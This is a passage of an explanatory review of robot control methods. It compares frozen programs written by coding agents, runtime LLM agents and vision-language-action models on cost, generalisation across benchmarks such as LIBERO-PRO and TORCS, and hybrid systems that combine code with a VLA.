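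More practice might also have helped. ASPIRE prepared for the two-pair task for about an hour. Wang and colleagues let their agents practise on the robot for much longer, and late in development their five-block stacking program completed 98.7% of its cycles. Their task and robot were different, but the result shows that frozen programs can work reliably on physical hardware.

On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues' frozen programs succeeded more often than the runtime agent, PyRUA-Lean, on precise tasks (74% against 38%) and long tasks (56% against 44%). When objects and layouts varied, the two were about level, with 41% for the frozen programs and 43% for PyRUA-Lean. The results come from separate evaluations that may have used different starting conditions.

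The paper also reports an overall average of 84.4% for the frozen programs, which is inconsistent with these figures. According to the paper, the average weights five groups of tasks equally, but even perfect scores in the other two groups would give an average of only 74.2%.

A third method, in which the model chooses one gripper position at a time, did much worse on the same benchmark. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) cites a test in which Astra used this method and succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials.

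### When preparation pays for itself

A frozen program has a high initial cost, while a runtime agent costs money every time. For the two-pair assembly, ASPIRE's preparation cost about $18.90 in model use, and each later run cost nothing. The runtime agent needed no preparation but cost an average of $4.47 per successful run. After n successful runs, its total cost is 4.47n, which exceeds $18.90 when

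n > 18.90 / 4.47 ≈ 4.2.

If the frozen program succeeded as often as the runtime agent, it would be cheaper from the fifth successful run. By the hundredth run, the runtime agent would have cost $447.

Preparing the frozen program took about 61.9 minutes. Each successful run then took 2.9 minutes, compared with 9.2 for the runtime agent. At a saving of 6.3 minutes per run, the frozen program takes less total time, including preparation, from the tenth successful run onward.

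But the frozen program succeeded in only two of five trials, while the runtime agent succeeded in all five. At that rate, the program fails an average of 1.5 times per success. The failures use no paid model calls, but someone may have to notice them, put the parts back and replace anything the robot broke. If each failure costs more than about $2.98 (1.5 × 2.98 ≈ 4.47), the frozen program never becomes cheaper. It has no break-even point for the four-pair assembly because it never succeeded at that task.

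Whether preparation pays off also depends on how much the runtime agent costs. ASPIRE's preparation for the pyramid cost $78.13. If success rates were equal, it would pay off from the seventh run compared with the standard agent, but only from the nineteenth compared with the accelerated one. Better or cheaper models will change these numbers and may also make preparation cheaper.

### Making runtime agents cheaper

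A runtime agent can reuse work from earlier attempts. Jia and colleagues had Astra save notes and programs after each attempt, including grasp settings that worked and corrections for past mistakes. Later attempts could use these and update the objects' positions. For the pyramid, the average time was 17.8% lower and token use 30.9% lower with notes from four attempts than with no notes. The accelerated version saved much more time, but the two methods could work together.

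The notes also helped a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which succeeded more often at the two-pair assembly with Astra's notes than without them. Its successful runs were also 34.3% shorter. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) reports a similar benefit when a model keeps its own working session. A model running on local hardware repeated a task after the researchers had rearranged the objects, and it made half as many tool calls and wrote about a third as many tokens as the first time.

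Another option is to train a smaller model to do the job. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and trained Qwen3.6, an open model, to imitate them, a method called distillation. The test tasks didn't overlap with the training tasks.

| Success rate | Qwen3.6 before training | Qwen3.6 after training | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.8% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| RoboTwin | 8.3% | 62.3% | 82.5% |

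The trained model is still a runtime agent, so the robot has to wait for it. People can run it on their own computers instead of paying for each call, but they need the hardware. A newer open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 33.7% and 48.0% without this training. It packed four objects into a box in all five trials on a physical robot, taking 582 seconds on average, compared with 413 for Astra.

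### Calling the model only when necessary

Many decisions during a task don't need a model. *ChunkAct* (2026) found that much of its agent's reasoning was redundant, so it prepares chains of perception and movement steps in advance. The model chooses a whole chain with each call and reasons again only when there is a real decision to make.

RHO can find such savings automatically. In one experiment, Elmaaroufi and colleagues used it to improve the harness around a model that stayed in control of a simulated robot. On the harder tasks, success rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, while tool calls fell by 27% and time by 20%. One change moved retries for failed object detection from the prompt into the code, so the model no longer had to handle each failure.

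Wang and colleagues suggest going further by having a frozen program do the routine work and call an agent when it gets stuck. Their Ethernet robot already worked partly this way, but the model checked every stage, and the gaps between movements took up 44% of one successful run. Calling the model less often would save time only if the program could detect when it needed help. In their tic-tac-toe task, the vision code once merged two touching rings and reported a failure even though the piece was in the right place. A false alarm like that would call the agent unnecessarily, and a missed failure would leave the program running after something had gone wrong.

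## Do written programs hold up when the task or scene changes?

A coding agent can prepare a program for one set of scenes, but a robot that keeps using it will eventually encounter others. Frozen programs are the harder test of generalisation because no model rewrites them for the new situation.

### Why a program might work somewhere new

Here are two ways to tell a robot where to release a block:

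```python
target = get_pos("bowl") + [0, 0, 0.15]    # 15 cm above the bowl
target = [0.45, 0.22, 0.15]                # where the bowl used to be
```

If someone moves the bowl 30 centimetres, the first line still gives the right target, because the addition is still correct there. A network that learned from recordings in which the bowl never moved may fail, because it could have done well in training by repeating one movement and making little use of the picture.

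The first line can still fail. Fifteen centimetres clears the rim of a bowl, but the arm might knock over a tall vase. The detector might return the position of a different bowl. The program might also accept only detections that score above 0.5, a threshold that worked in a bright room. In dim light the score could drop to 0.4, and the program would report that there's no bowl. If the bowl is upside down, the line runs without an error and the block slides off.

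### New positions and new instructions

The best VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that these scores largely reflect memorisation, so it swaps objects' positions or changes the instruction. For example, "put the moka pot on the stove" becomes "put the frypan on the stove", and a policy that ignores the instruction will still move the moka pot.

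Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0, their runtime agent, with the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on 30 of these tasks. In the object tasks, the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. The goal tasks include opening a drawer and turning on a stove. In the spatial tasks, the robot picks up a black bowl from a particular place, such as next to a ramekin. Each task had 50 trials under each kind of change. The last column shows Elmaaroufi and colleagues' later result for RHO, whose frozen program came from a long search in simulation.

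| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 | RHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tasks, new positions | 0 | 0 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| Object tasks, new instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 37 |
| Goal tasks, new positions | 0 | 0 | 38 | 26 | 51 |
| Goal tasks, new instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 56 |
| Spatial tasks, new positions | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 53 |
| Spatial tasks, new instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 62 |
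| Average | 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 45.0 |

CaP-Agent0 beats π0.5 by about five points on average, but only because of the new instructions, where it averages 16% and π0.5 averages about 1%. With new positions, π0.5 leads 25% to 20%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that policy code handles new instructions better than these VLAs do, but not the same claim about new positions.

The two systems' task-by-task results for new positions also differ greatly. π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on seven of the 30 tasks and never on 18 others. CaP-Agent0 succeeded at least once on 27 tasks but more than half the time on only three. Elmaaroufi and colleagues attribute π0.5's few high scores to memorised positions. Perhaps the swaps in those seven tasks left the important objects where the learned movement could still reach them.

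A new instruction is hardly a change for CaP-Agent0, because it writes its code after reading the instruction and was not trained on the old one. It still failed more than 80% of the time, mostly because of faulty perception and poor grasps, which have little to do with changes to the task or scene.

All three VLAs date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) evaluates a newer VLA on LIBERO-PRO with 20 trials per task, but its averages are hard to compare with those above because they also cover changes to the objects' appearance and to the wording of the instruction. A VLA that scored 90% on those two changes and 5% on the two in the table, new positions and new tasks, would average 47.5%, slightly more than RHO.

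The size of the change matters too. In GaP's grocery tests, the VLAs coped far better with small shifts than with swapped positions.

### What RHO's program had learned

RHO is the better test of whether a program generalises, because its program was complete before the changed tasks began. The search used 1,290 starting states from the original LIBERO tasks for practice and another 210 for validation. It did not include the swapped positions or the new instructions. π0.5 had also trained on the original tasks, but from demonstrations, whereas RHO's agents could run code in the simulator and see the reward.

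ASPIRE's higher scores on LIBERO-PRO say little about unexpected changes, because its agents practised on the changed tasks.

RHO's program averaged 51% with new instructions and 39% with new positions. Its one poor result with new positions was on the object tasks, where it scored 12%, below both CaP-Agent0 and π0.5. Elmaaroufi and colleagues traced this low score to code that the agents had added during the search. The change in positions moved the target item about 16 centimetres along one axis and put a different object in its old place, but the vision models still found the target with a confidence of at least 0.94.

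In 325 of the 439 failures, the gripper missed the item and the program wrongly recorded a successful pickup. To check the lift, the program searched for the item again near the gripper. It accepted matches with a score of only about 0.02, which could be the object now standing in the old place or noise in the image. The robot then moved its empty gripper to the basket and opened it.

In the other 114 failures, the program used up all 12 grasp attempts. It tried a fixed series of approaches from the sides and from above, using distances suited to the item's original position. It also had a general grasp planner. At the new position, the planner's confidence fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, but the planner still proposed grasps that could have lifted the item.

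The program had grown from 427 to 2,016 lines between an early version and a later one, largely because special cases were added for particular items. It succeeded in about a third of trials with barbecue sauce and orange juice, which had their own code, and in none with cream cheese, ketchup, tomato sauce or chocolate pudding, which didn't. New positions can't fully explain the failures on those four tasks, since the program also scored at most 4% on them with new instructions.

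A search that rewards success on a fixed set of scenes can therefore produce a program that overfits those scenes, as a network can. But with a program, people could find the faulty lift check in the code. A simple precaution would be to include swapped layouts in the validation set, so that the search rejects special cases that work in only one place.

### From exact positions to a real camera

The way a robot gets its information can also change. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of such a change using CaP-RL, which trains the language model that writes the programs. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the small model whose programs at first left out the step of picking up the red cube before stacking it.

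Training used a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, the simulator runs them, and each program i gets a score relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose two programs out of eight succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write code like the two that succeeded.

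During training, the programs got exact object positions from the simulator. With a camera, a correct program can fail because of a bad position estimate, and training would then penalize correct code. After 50 rounds of training per task, Fu and colleagues switched to ordinary perception, first in simulation and then on a physical arm.

| Success rate (%) | Simulated lift | Simulated stack | Simulated wipe | Real lift | Real stack |
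|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 25 | 4 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Model after training | 80 | 44 | 93 | 84 | 76 |
| Program written by a person | 93 | 73 | 100 | 92 | 84 |

The improvements are large and carried over to the real arm, though each real result rests on only 25 trials. Fu and colleagues attribute the transfer to Qwen having learned which functions to call and in what order. The real arm has the same functions, and the vision models behind them process the real images. A network that turns pixels into motor commands may instead rely on details of simulated images that a real camera doesn't reproduce. Unlike Qwen, DrEureka's networks had to train under many variations of the physics before they could run on a robot.

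The scores don't measure exactly how much the move to hardware hurt performance. Stacking succeeded more often on the real arm than in simulation in all three rows, including the one for the human program, so the real set-up was probably easier. The high-level primitives also handled the grasping, so a change of camera could cause fewer problems. CaP-RL is good evidence that programs can keep working after a change of perception and hardware when their primitives do, but it tested the model only on tasks it had trained on.

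### Do programs generalise better than networks?

The claim that programs generalise better is older than language models that write code. Verma and colleagues (2018) made it in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, using the car-racing simulator TORCS. Their method, NDPS, first trains a neural network to drive. It then searches a small programming language for a program that imitates the network, and adjusts the program to drive well.

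One program in this language keeps the engine speed near a target. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. If e is the gap between the target and the current engine speed, the program computes

3.97·e + 0.01·(sum of recent e) + 48.79·(change in e).

It reads two sensors, the engine speed and the car's position on the track. The neural drivers receive readings from 29.

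On the tracks used for training, the networks were faster than the programs. On new tracks, every network crashed and every program finished. This looks like strong evidence for programs, but Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the networks crashed because they drove too fast. They kept the network and its inputs and changed only the reward,

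β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|.

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. They reduced β from 1 in the original reward to 0.5.

Suppose a car enters a bend with sin θ = 0.3, so cos θ is about 0.95, and d = 0.4 in the simulator's units. With β = 1, the reward is V × (0.95 − 0.3 − 0.4), or 0.25·V, so driving faster increases the reward. With β = 0.5, it is V × (0.48 − 0.3 − 0.4), or about −0.22·V, so the car should slow down.

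| Lap time | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 networks) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13 networks) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4 networks) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4 networks) |

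With the cautious reward, most networks finished the new tracks, and on Ruudskogen they beat the program by more than half a minute. The table includes only networks that learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Training was therefore unreliable, but people can discard the failed networks before trying a new track. The networks' success with the cautious reward undermines the claim that the crashes came from using a network instead of a program.

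In a second benchmark, called Karel, an agent does a task on a small grid and then has to do the same task on a 100 × 100 grid. Earlier work found that programs did much better than networks on the larger grid. But the programs could check only the cells next to the agent, while one of the networks received the whole grid as input. A rule such as "follow the right-hand wall" is easy to learn from the neighbouring cells but hard to learn from a picture of the entire maze.

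Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs. They also gave the network its last action as input, because the local view can be ambiguous. On a staircase, for instance, the neighbouring cells look the same whether the agent is going up or down. With both inputs, the network scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five tasks on the large grid, while the programs did so on only two. On the fifth task, collecting markers, the network scored 0.04 and the programs 0.

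A third benchmark, Parking, gave less clear results. A car has to leave a space between two others, and the test spaces are narrower than those in training. The networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18% and the programs' from 26% to 16%, so neither approach is reliable here. The programs' rate fell less, but it started much lower. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, while none of the 15 networks did.

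### What remains of the claim

These experiments show that the earlier comparisons did not separate the effect of a policy's form from the effects of its inputs and how strongly it was optimised for performance. They don't show that programs generalise badly. A short program tends to ignore irrelevant inputs because it uses only a few, whereas a network may pick up accidental patterns in all of its inputs. People can remove this disadvantage by limiting the network to the relevant inputs, but they first have to know which ones those are.

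On LIBERO-PRO, it is similarly unclear how much of RHO's advantage comes from its code and how much from the vision models that supply the code's inputs. RHO's programs work from detected objects and their positions, while π0.5 works from raw images. Testing a network trained on the same detected positions would separate the two effects.

Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the racing programs would have generalised worse if the search had found programs that were faster on the training tracks. They didn't test this, but RHO's trouble with the object tasks is consistent with it. RHO's search had far more freedom than a small racing language allows, which let it partly overfit to the practice scenes.

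The case for programs is stronger on tasks that need an algorithm. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze called SparseMaze, which has so few walls that an agent can't just follow one, so the agent has to remember where it has been. They trained a network with memory on 20 × 20 mazes, and used FunSearch to look for a program. In FunSearch, a language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and the system runs and scores each one.

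After 21 rounds, the model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, had written a breadth-first search program. Breadth-first search visits every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. The same procedure works on mazes of any size. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes, while the network averaged 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

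This illustrates well why some programs generalise, but the comparison is limited. FunSearch ran only once. The network never learned the small maze, so its score on the large one is weak evidence about generalisation. Breadth-first search also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells as it explores, which a robot walking through a real maze couldn't do.

### Programs that play games

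In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for a much wider range of games. In their main experiment, the model still chose the moves and the code only checked that they were legal. Language models are prone to making illegal moves, which accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition.

The same model wrote the checking code, then revised it after the game reported which moves were illegal. The system kept a tree of versions and usually chose a promising one to revise, but sometimes tried others. After an average of 14.5 revisions, the code allowed only legal moves in all 145 games, including in new test matches of up to 1,000 moves. Chess took 64 revisions. The rule for how a bishop moves is the same in every position, so code that implements it correctly also works in positions that never came up during revision.

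Lou and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete players for 16 one-player games. These programs choose every move without calling the model. During the search, a program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and

H = 0.5 + 0.5·r

otherwise, where r is the game's reward from 0 to 1. A program that played legally but earned nothing thus scored 0.5, which gave the search something to build on. The search took about 89 rounds per game on average.

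| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs had the highest average, but GPT-5.2 with high reasoning beat them on five games, lost on three and tied on eight. It also played each game only five times, compared with 20 for the programs, so the small difference in averages isn't strong evidence that the programs play better. But the programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests with the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

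Each program plays only the game it was written for, and a new game requires a new search. GPT-5.2 can attempt a new game immediately. The text games also give their state in words and numbers, so none of the programs had to interpret a camera image.

The researchers didn't try complete programs for two-player games. They expected that anticipating an opponent would require code that simulates the game and searches through future moves, which is difficult to write for many text games. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead chose its own moves and used the legality checker, winning 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and losing 38.2%.

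## Where do end-to-end neural policies do better, and what do combined systems gain?

Code can check every move in a chess game because the rules are easy to state. Writing a rule for what a robot should do when a towel bunches up between its fingers is much harder, because the right correction depends on how the cloth lies, how firmly the gripper holds it and which way it is slipping. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can instead learn such corrections from recordings of robots handling cloth.

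### How a VLA produces movements

Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on robot data. Much of this data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, the robot's position and the commands. The model learns to predict the commands from the images and the robot's position.

These recordings take a lot of work to collect. Google's RT-1 learned from 130,000 of them. But Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) note in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* that robot datasets are still 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the text datasets used to train language models. NVIDIA made the data for its GR00T N1 model about ten times larger by adding synthetic videos. Physical Intelligence, which makes the π models, relies more on teleoperation and on people stepping in to correct the robot.

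A VLA predicts a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, all at once. Suppose a chunk holds 50 commands and the robot carries out 50 per second. If the robot uses the first 25 and then switches to a new chunk, the network gets fresh images twice a second. Using more of each chunk means running the network less often, but the robot takes longer to react if something slips.

The recordings may contain several good ways to do the same thing. If half the demonstrations pass 10 centimetres to the left of a bottle and half pass 10 centimetres to the right, a network that predicts the average will drive straight into it. π0 and π0.5 avoid this with a method called flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε,

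A_τ = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε,

for values of τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot is running, the network starts from new noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction. It ends up with a path on one side of the bottle or the other, depending on the noise.

All this is much faster than consulting a large language model. In *MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes and revises robot code one step at a time. Its planning calls took 16.1 seconds on average, long enough for the VLA in the example above to look at the scene about 32 times.

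A frozen program can also react quickly. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that programs written in advance ran at about 17 to 25 control steps per second, compared with 0.5 to 10 for systems that called a language model during the task. VLAs are therefore faster than agents that call a language model at runtime, but their main advantage over frozen programs is that they have learned corrections nobody had to write down.

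These corrections help when a measurement such as depth is slightly wrong, because a VLA can adjust its grasp using new camera images as the gripper approaches. Lai and colleagues compared depth measured by a camera with less accurate depth estimated from ordinary images. Programs that used only movement functions did much worse with the estimated depth, but programs that called a VLA were affected much less.

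Cloth is hard to handle with code for similar reasons. In a Google DeepMind test reported by Shi and colleagues, a Gemini model writing code without any demonstrations failed to fold a dress, mainly because its grasps were too imprecise. Jia and colleagues' runtime coding agent did fold a towel, though very slowly.

### How reliable are current VLAs?

Developers sometimes report very high success rates for their own models. According to Tsui and colleagues, Google's RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on more than 700 tasks from its training set, and its successor RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations. In tests like these, the developer chooses the robot, the tasks and the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do in another developer's laboratory.

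Lai and colleagues tested versions of π0.5 in simulation. The model succeeded in 97.2% of trials on the standard LIBERO tasks and 76.6% on RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two arms. Its success rate was only 25.5% on VLABench, which tests language understanding and common sense, and 9.6% on RoboDojo, which covers a wide range of skills. A VLA's high score on familiar tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on others.

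Scores on some of the harder tests have risen quickly with newer models. On the public leaderboard for RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, π0.5 scores 16.9% and the 2026 model Awomo-0.5I scores 64.4%. On RoboDojo's leaderboard, π0.5 scores 6.9% and WALL-OSS-1.0-lite scores 35.0%. Physical Intelligence has also released *π0.7* (2026), which it describes as a "steerable generalist" model. However, most of the comparisons below use π0.5 or other older VLAs.

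### Coding agents against VLAs

Shi and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a physical arm. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 writes the code, using tools that find objects, measure depth, plan grasps and calculate rotations. After each step, the model uses new images to decide whether to continue or rewrite the code. MAESTRO can also call a VLA, but not in this test.

The other systems were π0, π0.5 and a simpler coding agent, in which Gemini had to find the objects and choose the grasps itself. Each system had five trials per task, with different objects, positions and instructions. The scores measure progress rather than success, so lifting the mug earns 50 points, bringing it to the holder 75 and hanging it up 100.

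| Average progress (out of 100) | MAESTRO | π0.5 | π0 | Simpler coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a bowl | 98 | 70 | 74 | 84 |
| Fold a towel | 68 | 70 | 47 | 29 |
| Open a cabinet | 68 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Turn a cube to a given side | 88 | 30 | 23 | 52 |
| Cut a banana with a knife | 92 | 14 | 30 | 71 |
| Hang a mug on a holder | 69 | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| Clear a table, largest object first | 93 | 18 | 18 | 80 |
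| Erase written instructions, then follow them | 63 | 22 | 12 | 40 |

MAESTRO averages 80 across the eight tasks, and π0.5 averages 38. None of the systems used new demonstrations, and the VLAs had trained on a large dataset from the same type of robot, so the test was fair in those respects.

MAESTRO had other advantages, however. It could move its wrist camera to view an object from several sides, and it had separate models for depth and grasping. Two of the tasks also favour a system that plans in words, because they require remembering an instruction or sorting objects by size. The paper describes the comparison as "selected", so the five trials may not be typical. MAESTRO was also much slower, taking over 11 minutes on average in a separate test of clearing the table, while π0.5 took just over two.

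π0.5 came out ahead on the towel and the mug, where one would expect a VLA to do well. But its lead on the towel was only two points, and five trials are too few to confirm either difference.

MAESTRO's results also depend on how people packaged its tools. On three of the tasks, the simpler agent averaged 32.3 points, and adding only the perception, grasping and geometry tools raised this to 33.0. With the full harness as well, the average reached 76.9. The harness combines error-prone steps into single calls, includes advice on using the tools, and draws proposed grasps on the camera image so that the model can check them.

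Tsui and colleagues tested a coding agent in three simulators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script, ran it, checked whether the simulator reported success, and tried again if it didn't. Without demonstrations, it achieved 84.9% on LIBERO, 85.7% on ManiSkill3 and 96% on MetaWorld. The LIBERO result is close to the 86.0% that an earlier paper reported for π0.

Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that their agent got exact object positions from the simulator, whereas the VLAs worked from camera images. The agent also averaged between 2 and 26 attempts per task, depending on difficulty, and a task counted as solved if the final script worked. With a limit of ten attempts, it scored 70.6% on LIBERO. It never inserted a peg into a hole, despite having the exact positions of both. The experiment shows that a coding agent can find working programs without demonstrations, but not that it would match a VLA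 under the same conditions.

### An agent that calls a VLA

A coding agent can plan a task and leave the difficult movements to a VLA. When MAESTRO calls the VLA π0.5 to pick up an object, a separate vision-language model checks the camera about twice a second and stops π0.5 once the robot has picked up the object. This check is necessary because π0.5 does not signal when it has finished.

Shi and colleagues tested this arrangement on clearing the table:

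| System | Average progress (out of 100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 17 | 2 min 16 s |
| MAESTRO without π0.5 | 89 | 11 min 18 s |
| MAESTRO with π0.5 | 94 | 4 min 59 s |

The combined system was more than twice as fast as MAESTRO alone. Its five-point gain in progress means little, because MAESTRO had scored 93 on the same task without the VLA in the main comparison. Most of the progress on this task came from the coding agent, and the VLA mainly saved time.

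*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a runtime agent, either Codex or Claude Code, a short, fixed list of functions. Most move the arm or gripper predictably, and one runs a frozen VLA in short bursts. The agent moves the gripper close to an object, calls the VLA to grasp it, and checks the result. In one trial, the robot was already moving towards a basket when the agent noticed that the VLA hadn't picked up the cream cheese. The agent went back, called the VLA again, and finished the task.

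This lets the VLA start from a position that resembles its training data, even if the rest of the scene has changed. It also means that a failed grasp doesn't have to ruin the whole task. These are the results for the same VLA alone and with the better of the two agents:

| Success rate | VLA alone | VLA with agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-Pro, new positions and instructions | 50.0% | 82.4% |
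| RoboCasa365 | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 50.4% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 38.6 points on LIBERO-Pro is over a different system, RATS. The combined system's gain over its own VLA is 32.4 points.

Some of this gain comes from practice. Before most of these tests, the agent worked on one version of each task, where it could reset the scene and try again. It then saved the sequence of calls that worked and what it had learned from its failures. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent without these notes on the LIBERO-Pro goal tasks:

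| Success rate on goal tasks | VLA alone | With agent, no notes | With agent and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 45% | 79% | 87% |
| New positions | 42% | 31% | 87% |

The agent helped immediately when the instruction changed, but when the objects moved, it did worse than the VLA alone until it had practised. Adding a language model to a VLA is therefore not enough to handle every kind of change.

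### Code that overrides a VLA

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboArchitect*, put a program between the VLA and the robot. At first, the program passes the VLA's commands on unchanged. Claude Opus 5 then studies recordings of practice runs and edits the program to fix what went wrong. The system keeps an edit only if it raises success on the practice episodes, and stops after at most five rounds. A finished program might work like this invented example:

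```python
def act(image, robot, instruction):
    target = find_target(image, instruction)
    if is_jammed(robot):
        return move_up()                 # ignore the VLA
    if not near(robot.gripper, target):
        return move_towards(target)      # ignore the VLA
    return vla(image, instruction)       # let the VLA grasp
```

The programs fixed specific problems. One VLA kept pushing the arm into a juice carton, so the program detected when the arm was stuck and lifted it clear. Another reached for a frying pan because the pan stood where a moka pot had been in the training data, so the program located the moka pot first. A third pushed too gently to close a toaster oven's door, so the program made the VLA's movements larger.

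Wu and colleagues tested ten pairings of a VLA with a benchmark, all in simulation. Average scores rose from 9.7% to 43.3% on new scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. These averages include credit for partial progress on one benchmark, VLABench, so they are not pure success rates.

The largest gain came from a program that learned to bypass its VLA completely. X-VLA, a general-purpose VLA, scored 0% on new scenes with a WidowX robot arm because it kept the gripper open, while the program reached 87.5% using its own vision and movement functions. X-VLA's other test, on VLABench, also led to a program that controlled the robot itself. Without these two tests, the average on new scenes still rises from 11.2% to 36.6%, so overriding a VLA helped in other cases too.

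The program made much less difference when the VLA already suited the task. Wu and colleagues also developed one program for four benchmarks, using versions of X-VLA trained on each one, and the average score rose only from 45.9% to 47.0%. With RLDX-1, a VLA trained on RoboCasa365, success on new scenes in that benchmark didn't improve.

### When the combination helps

Lai and colleagues ran over 470,000 simulated trials to find out when code helps a VLA. A language model wrote programs that could use vision models, movement functions and a VLA, then revised them after 5 to 40 practice episodes per task. The finished programs ran without the language model. These are the results for programs by Claude Opus 5.5:

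| Benchmark | Main difficulty | VLA alone | With program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Familiar tasks | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| RoboCasa365, fixed base | Kitchen tasks | 29.1% | 37.6% |
| RoboCasa365, mobile base | Kitchen tasks while moving around | 6.2% | 28.8% |
| RoboMME | Remembering earlier events | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Four kinds of change | 58.6% | 95.4% |
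| VLABench | Language and common sense | 25.5% | 68.3% |

The gains are largest on tasks that require memory or reasoning, and when the scene or instruction has changed. On familiar tasks, the programs mostly leave the task to the VLA. This pattern is strong evidence that code can supply abilities these VLAs lack, because it appears across many tasks and the final tests used new starting states. But the programs were developed through practice on each task and the VLAs did not get the same practice, so the results don't show whether training the VLAs further would have helped as much.

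The language model also does better with the VLA. On the memory tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 17.3% of the time when it chose the gripper's positions itself. When it gave the VLA short instructions and marked the target in the image, it succeeded 51.9% of the time, slightly more often than the VLA alone.

Language models that write better programs may benefit less from the VLA. When LIBERO-PRO changed the task or the object positions, calling the VLA helped programs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but programs by Opus 5.5 did better with only vision and movement functions. This probably depends on the task, since LIBERO-PRO mostly involves picking things up and putting them down, and the programs had accurate depth measurements.

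Strong VLAs can also benefit from help with recovery. On RoboCasa365, the best programs used Awomo-0.5I in nearly every successful episode, but raised its success rate only from 64.4% to 65.6%. When a language model could step in after a failure and work through the recovery step by step, the rate rose to 77.3%. More than half of the episodes finished without the language model stepping in. The 65.6% and 77.3% figures come from the same study, but the 64.4% comes from the public leaderboard and may have been measured under different conditions.

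When the language model stepped in by replacing the program with a single untested recovery plan, it ruined more episodes than it saved. It did much better when it checked the result of each action before choosing the next.

### Is code a stopgap?

These results may mean that code makes up for a shortage of robot data. Shi and colleagues describe a prevailing view that general-purpose robots need a single model trained on huge robot datasets, and that robots lag behind language models because this data is scarce. If so, coding agents may become unnecessary as the datasets grow.

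The other interpretation is that a robot will still need separate planning and recovery even if its VLA is excellent, and that code is a good way to handle rare tasks. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that better tools and more robot data are complementary.

A company that builds VLAs doesn't necessarily think code is temporary. Jena and colleagues place Google's RT-2 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 among systems that store skills in weights, and Code as Policies and CaP-X among those that store them in code. But researchers at Google also developed Code as Policies, and researchers at NVIDIA worked on CaP-X.

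Good evidence suggests that more training can close some of the gaps. On LIBERO-Pro, the original π0.5 scored 11.0%, while the version that Zhang and colleagues used, trained on a larger set of LIBERO tasks, scored 50.0%. Part of this gain may come from training on tasks similar to LIBERO-Pro's changed ones. Even so, a low score for one version of a VLA may reflect its training data more than any limit of the approach.

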